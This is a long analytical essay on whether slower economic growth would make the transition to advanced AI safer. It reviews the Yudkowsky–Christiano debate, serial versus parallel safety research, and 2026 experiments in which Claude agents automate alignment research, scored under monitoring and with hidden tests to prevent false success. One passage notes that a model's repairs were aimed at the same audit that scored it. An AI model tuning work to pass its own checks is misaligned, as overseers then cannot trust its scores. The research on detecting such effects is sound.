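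Only human-made dangers such as nuclear war could bring the state risk anywhere near 0.1%. The yearly risk from these dangers does not depend only on the passage of time, so a slowdown that delays AI may also lower it. In addition, waiting exposes people to extra danger only if advanced AI would have ended that danger. The transition to nuclear weapons left a lasting state risk, and the transition to advanced AI could do the same. If λ′ is the yearly risk after the AI transition, the danger added by delay depends on λ − λ′. Waiting adds no danger if the two rates are equal, and it makes people safer in the meantime if λ′ is higher.

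According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered the state risks of the pre-AI world low compared with the transition risk from AI, which was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The same summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, which is whatever explains why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. If civilisations usually perish at about our stage, some danger ahead must be larger than it looks. AI is a poor candidate for that danger, since a system that destroyed its makers might spread through space and be visible itself. This would be a reason to worry more about state risks and give less weight to the benefits of delay. It is weak evidence, though, because the filter may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life.

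### Problems that arrive with progress

In *How useful is "Progress"?*, Christiano (2013) argued that faster progress gets humanity to the same destination sooner. A year later, in *On progress and prosperity*, he argued that progress matters little in the very long run.

He accepted that better technology improves the lives of the people who have it. But growth cannot go on for ever, and he expected society eventually to reach a point where further progress adds very little. People who live after that point gain almost nothing from society having reached it sooner. If the world of 1900 had magically replaced the world of 1800, life in the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and everything since would have happened a hundred years earlier.

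Progress might still help humanity survive until then. Christiano answered that almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs are of our own making. Asteroids, natural changes in climate and the ageing of the sun are slow by comparison. Technology gives people better ways to cope with dangers, but it also brings the dangers forward at almost the same rate. He thought he could have made the same argument in 1500. The argument covers economic and social progress as well as technology, and it amounts to a claim that the neutral baseline is nearly right for history as a whole.

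One commenter disagreed about where the main dangers come from, pointing to asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens. These dangers don't depend on human technology, and a more advanced society would be better able to survive them. They are very rare, but one of them is bound to happen over a long enough period. If progress continues for another thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to nearly 10%.

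Christiano thought the yearly risk was below 0.01%. He also pointed out that the relevant figure is the risk per year, not the total over a thousand years. If progress eventually makes people safe from these events, getting there a year sooner removes one year of exposure, however long the danger would otherwise have lasted. On his estimate, avoiding that year of exposure raises the chance of survival by at most 0.01 percentage points. For the same reason, speeding up all progress by 1% for a year does about as much good as cutting that year's natural risk by 1%. Cutting the risk directly ought to be far cheaper, because the world spends so little on protection against such disasters. The commenter replied that general progress at least has a record of success, while people have less experience of deliberately changing its direction.

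Others argued that a civilisation that begins to spread through space a year sooner can reach slightly more of it, and that if the eventual society is extremely valuable, an extra year of it might be worth a great deal. Christiano answered that the extra resources would be a tiny fraction of the total, so small changes in the chance of having a long future would matter more. These benefits of starting earlier would make the future better, but they would not make a safe transition more likely.

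In his 2013 exchange with Yudkowsky, he stressed that accidents and wars speed up less than people's deliberate projects do, which made growth good on balance. In 2014 he stressed instead that problems and solutions speed up at almost the same rate, which made growth unimportant compared with changing what progresses fastest. The two positions are compatible, because the first is mainly about the direction of the effect and the second about its size. In 2013 he had guessed that the benefit of fewer wars was several orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00002% harm he drew from Yudkowsky's account. A benefit three orders of magnitude larger would be 0.02%, which is still small. The positions conflict somewhat over war, however. If wars speed up much less than technology does, a world that develops faster goes through noticeably fewer of them on the way to advanced AI, and "almost the same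 rate" understates the advantage of growth.

### If the end of humanity also moves

Ord studied the same kind of uniform change but measured success differently. He pictures the value of human life at each moment as a curve running from today until humanity ends, and the value of the whole future as the area under it. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left, and delaying it shifts the curve to the right. The effect on the total value depends on whether the date of humanity's end shifts too.

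If humanity's end has a fixed date, as it would if the sun's death caused it, each year of delay adds a year at today's level and removes a year at the final level. The change in value is roughly *v*₀ − *v*ₑ, where *v*₀ is the value of a year now and *v*ₑ is the value of a year at the end. That is a loss if life gets better over time. If a dangerous invention causes the end, the delay postpones the end as well. Humanity then lives through every later year it would have had, plus one more year like the present, so the change is +*v*₀, which is a gain as long as life today is worth having.

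Ord treats a lasting change of pace separately because it stretches the whole curve instead of moving it. Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years and the value of a year rises steadily from 1 to 5.

| Change | The end has a fixed date | The end comes at a fixed stage of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everything happens one year later | −4 | +1 |
| Everything runs 1% slower from now on | about −20 | about +30 |

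The same slowdown can be a loss or a gain, depending on what eventually ends humanity. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord declined to say which kind of end is more likely, but he complained that studies of progress rarely address this question. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also brings humanity's extinction closer.

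These figures measure the total value of the future, which can change even if the odds of a safe transition don't. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity whenever it arrives, and otherwise the future runs to a fixed date. With the values in the table, a year's delay gains 1 if AI ends humanity and loses 4 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 3. The delay would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 80%. So people could have good reasons to want or oppose a uniform slowdown even if it had no effect on safety.

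Ord noted an exception involving state risk. Advancing progress by a year can be good even if it brings humanity's end forward, provided that it lets humanity skip that year's dangers rather than meet them sooner. The gain is the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the whole future, and the loss is one year at today's value. If the skipped risk is one in a million, the gain is larger when the future is worth more than a million years like the present one. Ord thinks the future could be worth far more than that, but he warns that there is little natural risk for progress to remove, while progress appears to be adding larger risks.

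## Whether safety research needs years more than it needs people

Wei Dai's race assumed that twice as many workers get through twice as much work, in safety research as much as in the rest of AI research. Yudkowsky thought that safety research gains much less than that from extra workers, and his argument for slower growth depends on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economic growth adds people and money to safety research and to the rest of AI research.
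2. Safety research depends more on insights that build on one another, so it is mostly *serial work*, which people must do step by step.
3. The research that leads to unfriendly AI is closer to *parallel work*, which many people can do at once. Its builders can put a system together from separate pieces, and they also gain more from raw computing power.
4. Faster growth therefore brings unfriendly AI closer by more than it speeds up safety research, and slower growth leaves safety research more of the time it needs.

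Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of mathematical insights. He wanted a theory of how an AI could keep its original goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, and he thought the most likely reason for failure was the number of steps needed to develop that theory. The problem of giving the AI the right goals in the first place came second.

### What extra researchers add

We can put numbers on the second and third premises by supposing that the speed of research is the number of workers, *N*, raised to a power:

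speed = *N*ᵖ

At a power of 1, work is perfectly parallel and doubling the number of people doubles its speed, while at a power of 0, adding people doesn't speed it up at all. Suppose, for illustration, that the power is 0.8 for capabilities research and 0.4 for safety research.

If growth doubles both workforces, capabilities research goes 1.74 times as fast and safety research 1.32 times as fast. Advanced AI that would have taken 40 years then arrives in 23, and safety researchers have made about 24% less progress by that point (1.32 / 1.74 ≈ 0.76). Halving both workforces instead raises the ratio of safety progress to capability progress by 32%. For a given change in the workforces, the effect on this ratio depends only on the gap between the two powers. If both powers were 0.4, doubling the workforces would bring AI sooner but leave the ratio unchanged.

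The model also strengthens Yudkowsky's point that richer donors and extra gifted researchers would help the rest of the field too. In the model, when the capabilities workforce doubles, the safety workforce has to quadruple to keep up, since 4 to the power 0.4 equals 2 to the power 0.8. Donors who give safety research the same share of a doubled income fall well short of that. Yudkowsky added that if growth brought technologies for raising human intelligence sooner, safety researchers might have done less before the technologies arrived and have less time afterwards. One commenter pointed out that people born with greatly enhanced intelligence would still need about fifteen years to grow up, and that AI is more likely to arrive before then if the economy grows quickly.

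Other commenters doubted that safety research is so hard to divide among many people. One said that institutions such as peer review turn much serial work into parallel work, and have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Another was more confident that progress in computer chips is serial than that safety research is, because chip research has had all the money it could use and safety research has not. Someone else said that humanity has plenty of technical talent that could work on a theory of self-improvement, but much less untapped philosophical talent for deciding which goals to give an AI.

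More researchers can also help when everything depends on one brilliant idea. Suppose that many people try independently, only the best idea counts, and the share of ideas with a value above *x* falls as *x* to the power −*α*. The expected value of the best of *n* ideas then rises roughly as *n* to the power 1/*α*. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, with *α* at 1.25, the exponent is 0.8, the same as for capabilities research in the example. If the best ideas stand out less, with *α* at 2.5, it is 0.4. Research can therefore be insight-heavy without being serial, and Yudkowsky's argument requires it to be serial.

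The case for more years is clearest if some stages of the research have a minimum length. Suppose safety research has six stages that must be done in order, and each takes at least five years however many people work on it. The research then takes at least 30 years. Yudkowsky compared deadlines 22 and 42 years away, so safety research could meet the later deadline but not the earlier one, whatever its budget. If there were only three stages, it could meet either deadline with enough people, and adding people might then help more than adding years.

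### More researchers or faster researchers

Katja Grace granted that safety research is more serial but questioned whether growth makes research more parallel. If the population stays the same, economic growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared, and can get further before a newcomer who knows nothing takes over. Her examples were self-driving cars and better coffee lids, which both leave researchers more time for research. She considered growth more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because people fit more into each year.

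In the model, faster researchers speed up both fields by the same factor, which by itself is neutral, as in Dai's race. The advantage Grace describes comes from the handovers. Suppose careers last 40 years, and it takes ten years to master safety research but only five to master capabilities research. If people learn and work twice as fast, training takes five years for safety and two and a half for capabilities. The productive share of a career rises from 75% to 87.5% in safety, and from 87.5% to about 94% in capabilities.

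| What growth brings | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Safety progress per unit of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers | 1.74 times | 1.32 times | 24% less |
| Researchers who work twice as fast | 2 times | 2 times | The same |
| Researchers who work and learn twice as fast | 2.14 times | 2.33 times | 9% more |

So whether growth helps or hurts safety depends on whether it brings more researchers or faster ones. The gain in the last row is also fairly fragile. It would become a loss for safety if speed doubled but both workforces also grew by more than about a quarter.

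Yudkowsky assumed that a richer planet has more AI researchers. Grace saw no obvious reason for their number to change much if everyone became more productive. Her view has some support, because wages rise with productivity. When output per person doubles, a research budget that keeps its share of the economy doubles too, but so do researchers' salaries, so it hires the same number of people. The number of researchers rises only if a richer society puts a larger share of its workers into research, or if growth gives more people the education to do it.

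Her account has two weak points. First, a doubled budget can buy more computing power even if it can't hire more people, and Yudkowsky thought computing power helped the wrong side. Second, growth may do little to help people think faster. A researcher who loses two hours of a ten-hour day to chores would gain at most a quarter more research time if the chores vanished. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up other things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she didn't find this obvious and said it would be a different argument from the one about parallel work.

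### The dispute over multiplying probabilities

Christiano's main objection was that the argument depended on too many claims. He split it into five, said he couldn't see how anyone could defend a probability above 50% for any of them, and put the chance that all five are true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied with his own probability estimates.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Future welfare depends mostly on whether AI is friendly | At most 50% | 5:1 to 10:1 (83% to 91%) |
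| The outcome will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 50% | No odds, as he did not see the relevance |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 50% | 2:1 to 4:1 (67% to 80%), together with the next claim |
| Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | At most 50% | Included in the odds above |
| A 1% economic boost this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | At most 50% | 10:1 or better (at least 91%) |
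| All of them | Under 1% | 51% to 66% |

The last figures in Yudkowsky's column come from multiplying his odds, taking the fifth claim at exactly 10:1. He had also changed that claim to cover only the direction of growth's effect, not its size. Five claims at Christiano's ceiling of one half each would give about 3%, so to get his figure of under 1% he must have put them below 40% on average.

Christiano then guessed how much harm growth would do if the whole story were true. A lasting 1% rise in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and a 1% rise for a single year might make it 0.002% worse. Multiplying the second figure by 1% gives 0.00002%. With Yudkowsky's odds, the harm from a one-year rise would be about 0.001%, which is at least fifty times as much but still very small. Both results are therefore small mostly because Christiano guessed that the effect would be small, and Yudkowsky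 did not estimate its size.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's method an "unpacking fallacy". Turning one route to an event into a long list of requirements can make the event look wildly improbable, even if it has already happened. A list of supposed requirements for a moon landing would include steps that turned out to be unnecessary and leave out other ways of getting there. People who make such lists also tend to forget that if the early claims are true, the later ones become more likely. He thought the third and fourth claims were the same claim, that insight-heavy safety problems need time. Merging those two and dropping the second leaves three claims, which would have a joint probability of 12.5% even at one half each.

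Christiano denied that this was a fallacy. He argued that Yudkowsky had described one specific chain of causes, and that the effect of that chain can't be more probable than the chain itself. The story could be wrong in countless ways, so its negation is not another single chain that can be broken into steps in the same way. Most events that did happen really were unlikely beforehand. The argument that any given lottery number will probably lose is a good one, even though it also applies to the winning number.

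Another forum member spent a few hours reading psychology research on such judgements. In one experiment, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", and doctors made similar mistakes. But these experiments split an event into alternatives, which raises people's estimates, whereas Christiano split an argument into requirements. They also don't show whether splitting makes estimates more accurate.

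Yudkowsky and Christiano both had a point, but they were partly answering different questions. To establish the direction of the effect, Yudkowsky only needed his premise to be more likely than its opposite. Suppose there is a 30% chance that safety research is more serial than capabilities research, a 10% chance that it is less serial, and a 60% chance that they don't differ. His premise is then probably false, but these odds still favour slower growth if there are no other effects. Christiano thought there were many others, including wars and accidents on the way to advanced AI, and weighing effects against each other depends on both their probability and their size.

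He also questioned whether the need for serial work would make faster growth harmful, even if Yudkowsky was right about the importance of theory. If a dam's safety depends mostly on understanding it before building it, it would be odd to conclude that adding people to the project makes them less likely to understand it in time, on the grounds that one of them might stumble on a crude way to build it. The analogy isn't perfect, since dam builders normally wait for the engineers, and Yudkowsky feared that AI developers wouldn't. Christiano also listed other possibilities, such as a world with two approaches to AI, one that ends well and one that ends badly, where extra serial thought makes no difference.

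### AI agents as safety researchers

In 2013, Yudkowsky and his critics were guessing about a theory that hardly anyone was working on. Much of today's safety research is experimental. Researchers measure how often a model deceives its users or helps with harmful requests, then change its training and measure again. This work is part of *alignment research*, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to hand parts of this research to AI agents, models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results.

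*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs little human help to reduce failures such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a harder problem. The copies had to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, as humans may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each solution was scored from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

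Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues suggested that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. If so, at least some safety research would be close to the parallel end of the scale. But they ran only nine agents, which tended to pursue the same few ideas unless each started with a different direction. When the team tried one of the best methods on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

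In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each one, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on three to five public tests.

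Chen and colleagues guarded against false success in three ways. They averaged the test scores so that a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also helped on the hidden test for all ten failures and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

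For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with the humans' 20%, but the 20% is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of the six.

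The five agents made about 150 attempts, or about thirty rounds each, and their scores kept rising from round to round. So the work was serial as well as parallel, and it went quickly because each experiment took half an hour. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. That comparison rests on a single run of each kind, but it is consistent with five connected researchers achieving more than five isolated ones.

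Grace assumed a fixed population, but the number of AI agents rises with spending on computing power, so growth can now buy more researchers as well as faster ones. Handovers also now take almost no time. Each round in this experiment began with a fresh session with no context from earlier ones, and the agent caught up by reading its own notes. A human newcomer to either field spends years learning it, while an agent needs only minutes, which removes most of the advantage that Grace expected serial research to gain from longer working lives.

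Some of the new research also can't start early. Chen and colleagues had a weaker Claude model repair an unfinished version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Its repairs were aimed at that same audit, so the scores probably overstate how close it came to matching the full training process. Nobody could have done this work before the stronger model existed. Research of this kind could therefore gain a great deal from ten extra years after such models appear, but little from ten extra years before. By contrast, people could have worked on Yudkowsky's theory at any time.

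### Research without a score

All of these successes involved problems with a score that a program could calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems without such a score. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on how far people can control the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

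They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the human authors'. But they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

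Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so money was not the obstacle. Time was not the main obstacle either, since they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with a different company's model. Two papers are a very small sample, though. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

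These weaknesses would also hold back capabilities research wherever it needs the same kind of judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that alignment research needs such judgement more. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they can't. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible once people rely on it, but they can't safely let it try. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

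Yudkowsky expected safety research to be slow because its insights build on one another. Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on the grounds that researchers may not find out when they are wrong. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, until experiments corrected them. If people wrongly conclude that an advanced AI is safe and release it, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

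Adding agents does less to solve this than one might hope, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* assessments have errors that are correlated with one another by an amount *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred assessments are worth fewer than five, and no number of them is worth more than five. Human researchers share blind spots as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlation to be higher among agents with the same training.

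We can combine the two kinds of work using Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *s* of the work cannot be split, *n* workers speed up the whole by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). Suppose, again for illustration, that *s* is 10% in capabilities research and 20% in safety research.

| Agents in each field | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Safety progress per unit of capability progress |
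|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Baseline |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 32% less |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 48% less |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 50% less |

In this example, agents can do four fifths of safety research and the field still falls behind, because the remaining fifth takes up more of the time. Chen and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own results. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so researchers need many long runs to see them. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. But the 10% and 20% could just as well be the other way round. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving known scores.

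Capabilities research may also face limits on how much adding researchers can speed it up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticised growth models, such as the power formula above, in which enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, make them and test them in turn. He proposed that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. At any given time there is a maximum speed of progress, though better tools can raise it.

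A ceiling weakens Yudkowsky's third premise. Capabilities research is the larger field, so it might reach its ceiling first. More money would then do little to bring advanced AI closer, while safety research, which has far fewer people and agents, could still benefit from more of them.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided among many workers. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and recording when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Running this test on one capabilities problem and one safety problem would give a rough estimate of the two powers in the model, although only for safety research whose results can be scored.

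## How much general growth affects the pace of AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether faster growth makes the transition safer, but both assumed that a faster economy would bring advanced AI sooner. Yudkowsky had, however, accepted an objection that Kawoomba made in a comment under his post: research is such a small part of output that almost any other effect can dominate it. Kawoomba also argued there that governments, above all the US Department of Defense, traditionally spent far more on research than even the largest companies. It was unclear whether a slump would raise or lower that spending.

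*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, compared with a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. AI spending is now large enough to show up in the national accounts. But this spending has grown so much faster than the economy that general growth explains very little of the increase.

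### From output to capability

Economic growth affects AI indirectly. In a richer economy, customers buy more advertising, software and cloud services, and savers have more to lend, so technology companies can invest more. These companies also decide how much of that investment goes to AI, and in recent years their decisions have affected the pace of AI far more than the size of the economy has.

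The money then has to become working chips with enough electricity to run them. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A slowdown today may therefore not have its full effect on computing power for two years. Sometimes the limit is supply rather than money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, noted that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, computer prices had fallen for decades before the AI boom but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. When chips are this scarce, smaller budgets partly lower their price instead of reducing the number of chips companies buy.

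Developers also compete with other users for existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses. If the total grew more slowly, the leading developers could outbid some of these users and carry on almost as before. Computing power can also move between leading developers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a rival.

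Finally, developers use some of this computing power to train new models. The amount of calculation used to train a model is its *training compute*, and increasing it has consistently improved performance. Capability also depends on algorithms and data, which advance at their own pace.

### How long a smaller budget delays AI

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer's budget falls to a fraction *b* of what it would have been, and compute grows by a factor *k* each year, the developer reaches any given amount of compute later by

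delay = ln(1/*b*) / ln(*k*) years.

If economic growth is one percentage point lower for five years, the economy ends up about 5% smaller than it would have been. If AI keeps the same share of output, its budget is also 5% smaller, which delays AI progress by about 12 days at fivefold annual growth. Halving the budget would delay it by about five months.

| | Compute grows fivefold a year | Threefold | 1.53-fold |
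|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if the budget is 5% smaller | 12 days | 17 days | 44 days |
| Delay if the budget is halved | 5 months | 8 months | 1.6 years |
| Time for a hundredfold increase in compute | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 10.8 years |

The first two rows assume that a budget cut immediately reduces training compute in proportion, and that compute then grows as fast as before from the lower base. They leave out falling chip prices and any cuts to other spending made to protect training, both of which would shorten the delay. The last row compares different growth rates, each sustained for the whole period. A fall from fivefold to threefold growth delays a hundredfold increase by about 16 months, far longer than the delay from a one-off halving of the budget.

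The estimate of fivefold growth is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold, which puts the first delay between 10 and 14 days. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. For example, if they made each unit of computing power three times as useful every year, a 5% smaller budget would delay a given level of capability by about a week, and a halved budget by about three months. These delays would be longer if the smaller budget also slowed algorithm research, which needs computing power for experiments.

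General economic growth matters little here because the fivefold annual growth in training compute comes mostly from rising budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance every year, which together give about fivefold growth. An economy growing at 3% a year accounts for less than 2% of that growth, measured in doublings. If training budgets stopped rising as a share of output, compute would grow only 1.53-fold a year (the last column of the table), and a smaller economy would then cause a longer delay.

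Compute growth could slow well before that. Developers have also been training each model for longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth would then fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. Leading developers have also been increasing their share of the world's computing power, which can't go on indefinitely. Once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's supply, which roughly tripled in 2025.

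### AI as a part of the economy

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, planned to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. ColoradoBiz puts yearly US output at $31 trillion, so the planned spending equals about 2.4% of US output. Adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to as much as 2.7%. The percentages only give a sense of scale, because some of the spending is abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. The figures also omit most of the cost of data centres that the companies lease.

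Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to about 1.2% of US output. It added less than that to growth because much of the equipment comes from abroad, and gross domestic product counts only what a country produces itself. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a US shop that buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which raises US output by roughly the $500 difference. Similarly, statisticians count an imported server as investment but then subtract it as an import.

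For 2025, this correction removes most of AI's apparent contribution. Some estimates had credited AI with as much as 92% of that year's US growth. In TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*, Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment close to zero. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* found that technology investment and imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out, except in the second quarter. TMGM's *US GDP* reports that the bank TD Securities estimated that AI lowered fourth-quarter growth by almost 0.6 percentage points. That figure calls for caution because importing a machine does not in itself reduce output. An estimate can show a loss if it subtracts equipment when it arrives but leaves out equipment waiting to be installed.

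AI investment appears to have contributed more to US growth in early 2026 than in 2025. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted an estimate of net imports. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reports their first-quarter result as 0.63 percentage points out of total growth of 1.6%. Coinlive (2026), which did not subtract imports, reported 1.34 points out of 2.0%. Soto and colleagues warn that their method depends on strong assumptions about which categories to include and how much of each is imported. The best available estimate is therefore a contribution near zero for 2025 and perhaps half a point or more for early 2026, with large swings between quarters.

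The US figures subtract imported chips, but those chips count towards the output of the countries that make them, such as South Korea and Taiwan. The US figures therefore understate how much AI investment adds to world growth.

### When AI drives growth

AI now also affects economic growth, the reverse of the effect people asked about in 2013. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributed the upward revision of US growth from 3.4% partly to stronger investment in AI and software. In the first estimate for that quarter, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3% (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

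AI could now advance more in years of fast economic growth than in years of slow growth, even if nothing outside the AI industry affected its pace. Comparing those years would therefore be of little use in predicting how a slump in housing or a rise in farm output would affect AI.

AI could raise output, and higher output could pay for more AI, but so far this loop is weak. If $100 billion of extra AI investment raised output by the same amount, and 3% of that additional output went back into AI, the return to AI would be only $3 billion. A stronger loop would require AI to raise productivity throughout the economy. Soto and colleagues found fairly steady productivity trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, though gains from earlier technologies took years to appear in such figures.

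AI investment can also hold back other parts of the economy. The National Memo describes businesses that cannot find construction workers, and says that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Ending the AI boom would free some workers and materials for other uses, so the economy would lose less than the total invested in AI.

### What a downturn would do

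The 12-day delay assumes that AI's budget falls in proportion to output. In a recession, the budget could fall much further. Two past downturns had very different effects on chip sales. After internet and telecommunications shares collapsed, US output still grew by about 1% in 2001, but worldwide chip sales fell by about a third and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. In 2009, after the financial crisis, US output fell by about 2.5%, but chip sales fell by only about a tenth and reached a new high in 2010.

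The milder recession hurt the chip industry more because it began with technology companies that had borrowed and built ahead of demand. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to look at how companies finance AI as well as at total output.

That financing has become less secure. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta was considering raising $95 billion.

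Investors have noticed, and at the end of October 2026 companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value in a day, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel contributed to the fall. In a November survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Customers seemed more confident, as none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies between May and July planned to reduce their AI budgets.

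If these five companies could spend only what their operations generated, they would have to cut investment by about 14%. At fivefold annual growth, a single cut of that size would cause a delay of about a month. A long period without growth in spending would matter much more. If worldwide spending on AI chips stayed at its 2025 level, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow nearly sixfold in three years, assuming no chips wore out, because each dollar buys better chips every year. If the stock kept tripling every year instead, it would reach that size in 19 months and grow 27-fold in three years.

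A fall in AI investment would also slow the wider economy. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that trouble at the large technology companies could spread well beyond them, especially as they borrow more. Edwards (2026) cited an analyst at Pantheon who found the weakness of other equipment investment "worryingly broad-based" in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. TD Securities estimated that total fixed investment would have fallen by 1.3% in the last quarter of 2025 without the AI boom, instead of rising by 2.6%.

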